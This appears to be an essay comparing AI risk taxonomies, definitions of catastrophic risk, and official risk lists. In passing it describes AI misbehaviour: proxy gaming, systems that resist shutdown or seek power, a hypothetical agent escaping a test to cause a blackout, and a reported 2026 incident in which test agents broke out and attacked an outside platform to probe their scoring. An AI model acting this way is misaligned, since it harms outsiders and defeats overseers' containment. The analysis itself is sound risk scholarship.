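Developers pay people to rate a model's answers and to mark examples of abusive text. In 2023, *TIME* magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label passages that included graphic descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The labels helped build a filter to keep such text from ChatGPT's users. Weidinger and colleagues refer readers to Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri on labellers' working conditions. Gray and Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019) describes people who do small paid tasks through online platforms. These workers spend unpaid hours searching for tasks, and a platform can close their accounts with little explanation.

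The 2022 taxonomy leaves these harms out because it covers only the risks of operating a model. Labellers suffer low pay and distress before the model is in use, and would do so even if the developer never released it. The taxonomy does cover an illustrator who loses commissions to the finished model. This limit is workable for researchers studying what a model's output can do to people, but it distorts comparisons of safety measures. Such a comparison counts the harm that a filter for abusive text reduces, but omits the distress of the people who labelled the examples for it.

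The economic reply also applies to labellers, who may have taken the job because the alternatives were worse. But the job can still be unfair, especially if the developer could afford higher pay, shorter shifts with disturbing material and proper counselling. A taxonomy that followed a model from data collection to use would at least list harms to labellers alongside harms to the users their work protects.

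## What counts as catastrophic, and how those risks are classified

Writers on AI use the word "catastrophe" only for very large harms, but they disagree about how large. Some definitions start at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, and others at 100 million deaths. A few also require a particular cause, so one disaster can count as a catastrophe while another that kills the same number of people does not.

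### Thresholds in law, industry and philosophy

California enacted SB 53, a law on developers of the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

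- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Neither law counts a fall in share value as property damage. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's governor has signed the act and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states had considered a higher threshold for the number of people harmed. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people, and the unofficial *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives 100 or more for New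 York's original bill.

OpenAI sets its threshold much higher. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover lesser harms. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same economic figure but referred only to "many individuals" instead of thousands. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included the idea of severe harm in its definition of "systemic risk", a term from European Union law. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way, so the figures may change again.

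Academic writers often use "catastrophic" for far larger harms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or cause something morally as bad, in one event or several connected ones. Forecasters need a definition that lets someone check afterwards whether a catastrophe happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years.

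The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently reduce that life's chances of a good future. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dictatorship, and neither depends on a number of deaths.

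### One blackout under seven definitions

Suppose a company tests how well its new AI agent can hack. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs, to achieve a goal. The company tells the agent to attack a simulated network, but the agent gets onto the internet and shuts down a real electricity grid in winter. The blackout kills 300 people, and fires and burst pipes cause $4 billion in property damage.

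| Definition | Smallest harm that counts | Does the blackout count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Yes |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad | No |
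| Forecasting tournament | More than 10% of humanity killed within five years | No |
| Bostrom | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | No |
| Ord | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | No |

If a criminal gang instead directs the agent at every step and the same 300 people die, the two state laws, on a plain reading, no longer cover the blackout, because humans supervised the cyberattack, the agent obeyed its user, and nobody used a listed weapon. The laws define a catastrophe partly by its cause. That is reasonable if the aim is to regulate developers, but it makes the definition a poor measure of how bad an event is.

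The "single incident" rule matters even more for comparisons with social harms. If a popular chatbot recommended dangerous doses of a painkiller and 5,000 people died in separate households, no single incident would come near 50 deaths, but the total would reach OpenAI's figure for severe harm. Those deaths might still fall outside OpenAI's process, because bad medical advice is hardly novel. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI treats a capability as risk-relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

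Among the larger thresholds, an event can also meet a higher one without meeting those below it. A pandemic that killed 200 million people would be catastrophic by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition but would fall below the tournament's threshold, and it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed fewer people than the blackout.

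### Four causes of catastrophe

A threshold sets how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, and a taxonomy can then classify the ways it could happen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classifies them by cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, and an AI race has an environmental one because the pressure comes from competition. Organizational risks have accidental causes, and the risk of rogue AIs comes from within the AI system.

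Hendrycks and colleagues open their discussion of malicious use with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with a toxic chemical in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. A chemical hurts people near where it is released, but an infectious disease can spread around the world, so an equally small group could do far more damage with a disease. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. If each of those people had a one in ten million chance of causing a pandemic in a given year, the total would be about 0.3% a year. If AI made ten times as many people capable, it would rise to about 3%. The calculation assumes that the newcomers are as competent as the experts and as likely to attack, and either assumption could be wrong.

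Malicious use also includes propaganda and the deliberate release of destructive AI agents. A month after GPT-4 came out, someone turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a warning about what a more capable agent might do. Governments can also misuse AI, for example by restricting powerful AI to a trusted few after a terrorist attack and putting everyone under surveillance. Those few could then use the AI to make their power permanent.

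An AI race could cause a disaster that nobody intended. Two rival countries might let AI systems retaliate automatically because human officers are too slow. If one system mistakes a technical fault for an attack and strikes, the other strikes back, and the war may be over before anyone understands how it began. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the stock market crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes, though the market recovered quickly. They also recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false, when an automated system might have launched a counterstrike.

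Leaders could accept such a danger knowingly. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, automating weapons carries a 10% chance of catastrophe or extinction, and refraining carries a 99% chance of losing a war. A leader who regards defeat as the end of the nation may choose to automate. If two rivals both make this choice and the dangers are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and neither has gained an advantage.

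Companies face a milder form of the same pressure. As competition from foreign carmakers grew, Ford planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months, and the car's fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect careful AI developers to fall behind careless ones in the same way. They also expect firms to replace staff with AI to keep up, which could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems.

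Organizational risks are accidents like Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A developer might leak a dangerous model by mistake, or fail to stop a thief from copying it. A mistake is more likely to stay small if staff can raise concerns, outsiders audit the work, and there are several layers of defence. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a million times. They would fail together more often if something weakened all of them at once, such as a manager cutting the budget for all three.

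The rogue AI category starts from a technical problem that Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. Developers train a system to raise a measurable score, and the system may find ways to raise it that they never wanted. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could do serious damage in one that can act on its own across many computers. Such a system may resist being switched off, because it can't raise its score once it is off. The category also includes goals that drift over time, systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and systems that appear to be under control when they are not.

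### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from the people behind the technology. The two computer scientists, both at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a taxonomy with no gaps, so they borrowed a method from safety engineering. An engineer draws a tree of questions in which the answers at each branch cover every possibility, and every failure must then end up somewhere. Theirs has five questions:

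1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, this is willful indifference.
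5. Were they acting for a state? The last two types are criminal weaponization and state weaponization.

Critch and Russell give stories for the first four types. One story about diffusion of responsibility describes a cycle that no company or police force created alone. It begins with discrimination in hiring, when employers use a free algorithm to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start to steal. The police use the same algorithm, so they suspect and arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests makes the algorithm's next predictions worse.

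In their other story of this type, companies automate their management and then most of their other work, because rivals that automate more slowly go out of business. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they can run without human input. By then people depend on these firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down, even as the firms use up farmland and drinking water. Each step looks beneficial, or at least unavoidable, to the company taking it.

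Critch and Russell illustrate "worse than expected" with a technology company that releases a tool to draft email replies and explain them to the user. The tool gets more positive feedback when its explanations make people nervous about offending someone, so it learns to make them nervous, and after some years a large part of the population trusts other people less. This is another case of proxy gaming, but Critch and Russell classify it by what the company expected. If employees raise the alarm and the company carries on because the product is profitable, the category changes to willful indifference.

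Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, such as one that sorts AI disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own taxonomy is inconsistent about people who misuse an honest company's product. Its tree of questions is about what the creators intended, which would put such misuse under "bigger than expected", "worse than expected" or willful indifference. But their discussion of criminal weaponization includes people who convert a delivery drone to carry explosives, which the drone's makers did not intend. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by making malicious use a category for anyone who uses AI to do harm.

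Neither taxonomy uses a numerical threshold. Critch and Russell describe "societal-scale" harms, which include harms to individuals if they are widespread enough. The 5,000 scattered overdoses could therefore qualify, even though they fall outside SB 53.

### The blackout under both taxonomies

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' classification, the blackout that began with an escaped agent is primarily an organizational accident, because the company failed to contain its own test. If managers skipped a check to release the agent before a rival's, the AI race was also a cause. If the agent left the simulated network because its training rewarded successful attacks of any kind, part of the cause was in the system itself. One event can therefore belong to three of the four categories, and each suggests a different remedy: better containment, rules that bind all competitors, or a change in training.

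Critch and Russell's tree assigns an incident to one type at a time. A single company made the agent and expected the test to have no effect on society, so the blackout was "bigger than expected", a type that explicitly includes laboratory leaks. If an internal memo showed that managers knew the agent could escape and might damage public services, the type would change to willful indifference. This classification is useful to a court deciding who should pay, but it depends on evidence about what people knew. The tree has no separate type for harmful behaviour that arises inside the AI system, so an engineer would learn little from it about what to fix.

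### Evidence from 2026

Real agents have since done something like the first half of the blackout story. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

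The intrusion supports two of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories. OpenAI failed to contain its own test, which is an organizational accident, and an attack aimed at the scoring program looks like a step towards proxy gaming. The agents' conduct also seems to match SB 53's description of a cyberattack without oversight, but the size of the harm does not, since Business Standard mentions no deaths, injuries or property damage. The intrusion is good evidence that containment can fail and that agents may attack outsiders when it does, but a single case can't show how often such failures would kill people.

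Some evidence concerns what a model can do. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was not involved in the July intrusion.

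This finding establishes a hazard, but the risk depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards work and how quickly others repair their systems. OpenAI has made Astra less willing to comply with harmful requests and monitors its activity. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Defenders can also use such a model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and Hendrycks and colleagues left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The finding comes from OpenAI, which sells the model and may benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But reaching this level also brought extra work and restrictions, which gave the company a reason not to exaggerate.

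For biological weapons, the most direct experimental evidence is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices did practical laboratory work, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the work. This is evidence against the idea that models of that generation could turn large numbers of novices into capable biologists, which the argument about 30,000 people depends on. But few participants in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not test whether models help people who already have training, and the newest models in 2026 are considerably more capable.

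There is much less evidence for the largest outcomes. Nobody has observed an AI system gaining lasting power over people, or a war that began with automated retaliation. Arguments that these could happen still rely on theory and on comparisons with other technologies.

### Objections, and the argument against waiting

Both taxonomies rely heavily on fiction. Hendrycks and colleagues say in a footnote that they used stories, imagery and a simplified style because they were writing for a wide audience. A story can show how one event might lead to another, but it can also make an unlikely sequence feel likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it, even though it can't be. If a path to disaster needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance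 of completing the whole path is about 3%.

The reply is that there are many paths to catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five, including takeover by a misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, and a war to stop a rival from building powerful AI. They argue that these paths rest on substantially different assumptions. Someone who thinks AI systems will stay obedient has a reason to dismiss takeover, but obedient systems would make misuse easier. If five independent paths each had a 3% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%. This answers the objection only if the 3% figure is roughly right, and nobody has the data to calculate it.

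There are no earlier AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use Chernobyl, the Ford Pinto and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. These cases show that competition and carelessness can cause disasters. They can't show how often, because a fair rate would have to include all the reactors, cars and factories that operated safely. None of these disasters came close to ending civilisation, either.

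Hendrycks and colleagues' main argument for acting anyway is that waiting for more advanced systems may leave it too late. People usually learn safety from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. This works because people are still alive to build better planes. Extinction would leave nobody to use the evidence, so an observed case can't be a condition for taking the risk seriously.

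This is a strong argument for studying existential risks early, but it applies less well to smaller catastrophes. A society that suffers the 300-death blackout, however terrible, can still investigate it and change its rules. The argument also doesn't help people choose which dangers to prepare for, since they can imagine any number of irreversible disasters and cannot prepare for all of them. Small failures help somewhat with that choice, because investigators can study an intrusion like the one in July and test whether the next agent behaves the same way, long before anything irreversible happens.

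Precautions can do lasting damage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government trying to prevent AI-assisted terrorism could overcorrect and entrench a totalitarian regime, one of the catastrophes they list. If the chance of terrorism turned out to be tiny, people would have given up their freedom for very little protection.

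## Lists that combine both kinds of risk

Suppose an interior ministry uses a language model to read the private messages of 10 million people and flag anyone who criticises the government. Because the model understands a minority language poorly, it wrongly flags 0.5% of that language's one million speakers, compared with 0.1% of the other nine million people. In the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, this is illegitimate surveillance, and the higher error rate is also a form of discrimination. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the surveillance could be a step towards a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

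The two descriptions can imply opposite remedies. If the developer improves the model until the error rate is 0.1% for everyone, the number of people wrongly flagged falls from 14,000 to 10,000 and the discrimination ends. But the ministry then has a better surveillance tool, which makes the regime harder to remove. A list that combines social harms with catastrophic risks needs to include both descriptions.

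### The two lists side by side

This table compares the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues with the four categories of Hendrycks and colleagues, subject by subject.

| Subject | Area in Weidinger and colleagues | Category in Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair treatment | Discrimination | None |
| Worse service in some languages | Discrimination | None |
| Leaks of private information | Information hazards | None |
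| Falsehoods that nobody intended | Misinformation | None |
| Propaganda | Malicious uses | Malicious use |
| Surveillance and censorship | Malicious uses | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious uses | AI race |
| Misplaced trust in human-like systems | Human-computer interaction | Malicious use |
| Lost or worse jobs | Automation, access and environment | AI race |
| Environmental damage from running models | Automation, access and environment | None |
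| Military escalation | None | AI race |
| Accidents and leaks at AI developers | None | Organizational risks |
| Systems that seek power | None | Rogue AIs |

Propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses appear in both lists, but usually on a different scale. In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues worry that a model could help someone write malicious code, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry about cyberwarfare between states. Weidinger and colleagues also discuss inequality and job quality. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss mass unemployment, and add that some people who lose their livelihoods might retaliate by releasing dangerous AI systems.

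The lists are most similar on propaganda. Weidinger and colleagues include a general loss of trust in shared information among the possible harms. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people who no longer know whom to trust and retreat into groups that share their beliefs, which would make it harder to cooperate on any problem, including the dangers of AI. They also consider the opposite problem, in which a few companies or governments control the only sources people still trust.

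Stereotypes have no category of their own in the catastrophic list. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that AI systems have learned racist and sexist views, but only as an example of bad values that could become permanent. Power-seeking systems and military escalation are missing from the social list. Weidinger and colleagues left out long-term risks on purpose, and Hendrycks and colleagues set out to write about catastrophes, so these gaps don't show that either group thought the missing risks were unimportant.

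### Why matching the names is not enough

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, observe that risk taxonomies often cover the domain of a risk, who or what caused it, and its consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues sort consistently by cause, while Weidinger and colleagues mix several principles, so categories with almost the same name can have different contents in the two lists. The "malicious uses" in Weidinger and colleagues' list all involve someone who intends harm, but "malicious use" in Hendrycks and colleagues' list also includes a government that becomes totalitarian while trying to prevent terrorism.

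The lists also emphasize different victims. Weidinger and colleagues focus particularly on groups that are already disadvantaged, such as the minority whose language the ministry's model misreads. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with "vast numbers of people", and in the worst cases with everyone. In the ministry's case, that means all 10 million people whose messages it reads, plus later generations if the regime lasts. An analyst could miss the extra burden on the minority by looking only at the whole population, or the surveillance of everyone else by looking only at the gap between groups.

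Reversibility is harder to compare, because both lists contain a version of the same problem. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a model can preserve the norms of the time when it was trained. Their example is a chatbot that defines a family as a married man and woman with children, which leaves out single parents and same-sex couples. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could make a society's present values permanent. They ask readers to imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with the systems' moral views.

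Whether such a mistake is permanent depends more on who controls the system than on the mistake itself. A company that receives complaints can retrain its chatbot to describe families better. But the same mistake could last for generations if the only people who can retrain the chatbot benefit from the old norms and can't be replaced. The same stereotype can therefore be a reversible social harm in one country and part of a permanent loss in another.

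Both lists cite some experimental evidence. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The system generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. Both tests establish a hazard, although the drug-design system was not a general-purpose chatbot.

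The difference in evidence grows in the steps between hazard and harm. A stereotype can demean someone as soon as they read it, but a candidate molecule can kill people only after someone makes, stores and releases the chemical, and there is much less evidence about how AI changes those steps. Hendrycks and colleagues fill some gaps of this kind with stories. They also say that some of their catastrophes are incompatible. For example, a human dictatorship cannot last forever if AI systems replace humanity. Their list is therefore a set of possibilities that cannot all happen, whereas the harms on the social list can all happen together.

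### How the AI Risk Repository merged 74 lists

The largest attempt to combine both kinds of risk is the AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Slattery and colleagues began in April 2024 by searching for documents that classify AI risks. They collected 17,288 records from this search, citations and experts.

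Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using a program that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising documents first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when more screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. The program ranked one paper that the team already considered essential several thousand places down the queue, and the researchers reached it only after switching to a different learning method. They then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. People later recommended another 122, and the team added 31 of them.

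Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English and those that covered only one sector or one category of risk. The second rule suits a search for broad frameworks, but it would keep a detailed classification of biological weapons or hiring bias out of the database.

According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Repository began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. Updates in December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025 added more frameworks, bringing the total to 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks.

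To sort the entries, Slattery and colleagues used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers choose an existing scheme, try to place every item in it, and change the scheme when items don't fit. They chose the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues because it was comprehensive and its authors' related papers were among the most cited in the collection. Three groups of entries most often failed to fit:

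- failures and limits of AI systems, including systems that pursue goals of their own;
- security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them;
- competition between developers, and other failures of governance.

Slattery and colleagues added subdomains for attacks, competition and governance to existing areas, and created a new domain for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The result has 24 subdomains in seven domains, six of which correspond to the original areas. The new domain is the largest, with 26% of all entries, so the original taxonomy, the best available for social harms, had no suitable place for many of the risks other researchers were writing about.

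The starting framework still affects the resulting categories. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that an existing framework acts as a "lens". If they had started from the four causes in Hendrycks and colleagues, they might have made job losses a subdomain of competition instead of placing them beside environmental damage.

They classified causes separately because they found that some frameworks described how risks arise while others described the resulting hazards and harms, and neither kind of category fit both. For causes, they started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists eight ways AI could become dangerous, combining two stages (before and after release) with four sources (deliberate action, mistakes, the environment and the system itself). The people sorting the entries found "cause" too vague to apply, so they instead recorded whether a human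 or an AI system acted.

This second classification lets users compare how researchers explain different risks. Researchers attribute the outcome to an AI system acting intentionally in 51% of the entries about AI pursuing its own goals, but in only 4% of those about false information. An outcome counts as intentional if whoever was pursuing a goal expected it. These figures describe how people write about AI, not how often AI systems have such goals.

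### What the merger loses

The number of entries in a subdomain of the MIT AI Risk Repository does not measure the size of the risk. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries and competition between developers for 1%, but in the repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts put competition among the five risks with the most severe expected harms.

The number of entries depends heavily on how finely authors divide their subject. The 13 frameworks added in December 2024 contributed about 300 entries, an average of about 23 each. The nine added the following April contributed about 600, an average of about 67 each. If one author lists "toxic content" and another lists profanity, pornography, hate speech and incitement separately, the second contributes four times as many entries without describing any more harm.

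A few documents can also have a large effect on how many entries a risk gets. Risks from many AI systems interacting appear in 7% of the documents and make up 3% of all entries, while worse performance for some groups appears in 16% of the documents but makes up only 1% of entries. Slattery and colleagues also include the 2021 report, the 2022 paper and a 2023 paper, all with Laura Weidinger as first author. These overlap heavily, so some concerns enter the database three times.

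Putting each entry in only one subdomain also loses information. Slattery and colleagues recognise that many risks belong in several, but they assigned each to the "single most relevant category". An entry about the ministry's surveillance would probably go in the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence. It would then be missing from the subdomains for privacy, concentration of power and unequal performance, though it involves all three.

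Autonomous weapons show the same problem on a larger scale. Slattery and colleagues accept that such weapons could cause harm through malfunction or loss of control, but they usually place them under malicious actors and misuse. A war that started because a weapon misread a sensor could appear in the same domain as a deliberate terrorist attack, where someone looking for ways to prevent accidents might never find it.

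These choices also affect how the two original lists compare. According to Slattery and colleagues, the 2022 paper covers 13 subdomains and Hendrycks and colleagues cover six. The two lists share three: influence and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and concentration of power with unfair distribution of benefits.

The two papers match on power and benefits partly because the category is broad enough to include different problems. Weidinger and colleagues write about unequal access, where people can't use AI because of paywalls or poor internet access. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about totalitarian regimes that would be extremely difficult to dismantle. A government could solve the access problem by giving everyone a free chatbot, but that wouldn't help prevent a dictatorship.

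The comparison also misses some overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of mass unemployment, but their paper has no mark in the subdomain for inequality and employment. Both lists discuss the loss of a shared view of reality, but neither has a mark in the subdomain for it. This is probably because these warnings are part of broader entries that were classified under other subdomains. The original documents are therefore a better guide to whether two lists agree.

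### Two official lists

Official bodies have also combined the two kinds of risk. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from help with weapons to the theft of intellectual property. NIST lists them alphabetically, not by severity, so chemical and biological weapons come just before "confabulation", its word for hallucination.

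The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups AI risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

This table shows which subjects have a clear place among the main headings of each list.

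| Subject | NIST profile (2024) | International report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation and propaganda | Yes | Yes |
| False or unreliable answers | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Environmental damage | Yes | No |
| Job loss | No | Yes |
| Loss of control over AI | No | Yes |

The lists agree on deliberate misuse, a risk that readers can accept even if they doubt that AI systems will ever seek power. The lists differ largely because of their rules for inclusion. NIST limited its profile to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so it has no heading for loss of control. The same rule might produce a different list today, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. That incident, however, falls far short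 of a permanent loss of control.

The newer edition of the international report concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable AI. The 2025 edition was broader, with sections on subjects such as bias, privacy, the environment and copyright. A minister who read only the newer edition would therefore learn less about discrimination. The change of scope does not mean that these harms became smaller between the two editions.

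### A law that had to choose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. The choice of which risks to include matters more in a legal duty than in a research report, because companies must spend time and money on the risks the duty names.

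Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

These developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Discrimination can be considered here, but the developer makes the initial judgment about whether it amounts to a systemic risk.

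The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a separate list of risks for potential consideration. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act objected that legislators had never meant to make it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code kept discrimination off the mandatory list.

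The best legal argument for this choice is that the act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Even a small, old model can discriminate, and in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, only the oldest model showed a significant preference for white-sounding names. Helping an expert design a weapon or escaping human control is much more likely to require greater capability.

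There is also a practical argument that a developer's general test for discrimination might add cost without showing whether a particular employer treats applicants fairly. Much discrimination depends on how an employer or a public office uses a model, and the developer may know little about that. The act has separate rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, and discrimination law applies as well.

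But the same definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights and effects that spread widely as other companies build on a model. The act's introductory text also refers to harmful bias and discrimination. If thousands of employers use the same model, each may see only a slight bias in its own decisions. The developer could find the pattern once and correct it for everyone, so rules for individual employers are a poor substitute for correcting the model.

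A company that can decide for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk has a reason to decide that it isn't, because looking for discrimination takes work and finding it creates more. Mandatory testing would remove that choice, but the tests could still be poor. For instance, a developer might test for discrimination based on names but miss discrimination based on dialect.

The disagreement depends largely on what "specific" means. If it covers only risks that less capable models can't cause, ordinary discrimination should stay off the mandatory list, but so should some manipulation, because propagandists can also use weaker models. If it also covers harms that highly capable models make much more widespread, both could qualify. Anyone who wants to include manipulation but not discrimination would then need evidence that manipulation increases more with capability. Experiments by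 Hackenburg and colleagues offer some support, since the AI systems' speed and number of claims seemed to explain their advantage over human debaters, but the experiments did not compare this effect with discrimination.

Neither interpretation measures how much harm a risk causes. A harm that affects millions of people could fail the test because older models also cause it, and a much less likely harm could pass because only the newest models make it possible. The code's four mandatory risks are therefore not the EU's ranking of the worst harms.

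### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act and the international report both use the term "systemic risk", but for problems that barely overlap. In the AI Act, it means a risk that comes from the capabilities of powerful models and has large effects. The international report uses it for risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, whether or not any one model has a dangerous capability.

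The international report classifies none of the EU code's four mandatory risks as systemic. It puts weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The risks it does call systemic include effects on jobs and human autonomy, which are not among the EU's four. A developer could therefore assess every systemic risk the EU code specifies without studying job losses.

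## Whether social harms can add up to a catastrophe

Most writers on existential risk have imagined a single event that ends or cripples humanity. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock causes a collapse that civilisation can't recover from. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the harms in AI ethics taxonomies could also help cause an existential catastrophe.

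### One event or many

The best-known decisive story is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power supplies to make more paperclips, and it kills people because they might switch it off. One system causes the whole disaster, and everything it takes over makes it harder to stop.

In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each damage some part of society, and the damage spreads. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. She borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A small fault can grow as it spreads through connected parts and push the whole system past a threshold, as when the failure of one power station brings down a grid.

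Suppose a cyberattack cuts off the power and does damage that would take one engineer 300 days to repair. The electricity company has 100 engineers, so the power is back in three days. Hospitals have generator fuel for four days and stay open. Now suppose the company has hired few beginners for ten years because AI does their work, and it has only 60 engineers left, so repairs take five days. The hospitals could still manage with a fuel delivery, but false posts about a long shortage have led people to buy up all the fuel, and patients die on the fifth day. The hospitals could have coped with the attack, the smaller workforce or the false posts alone.

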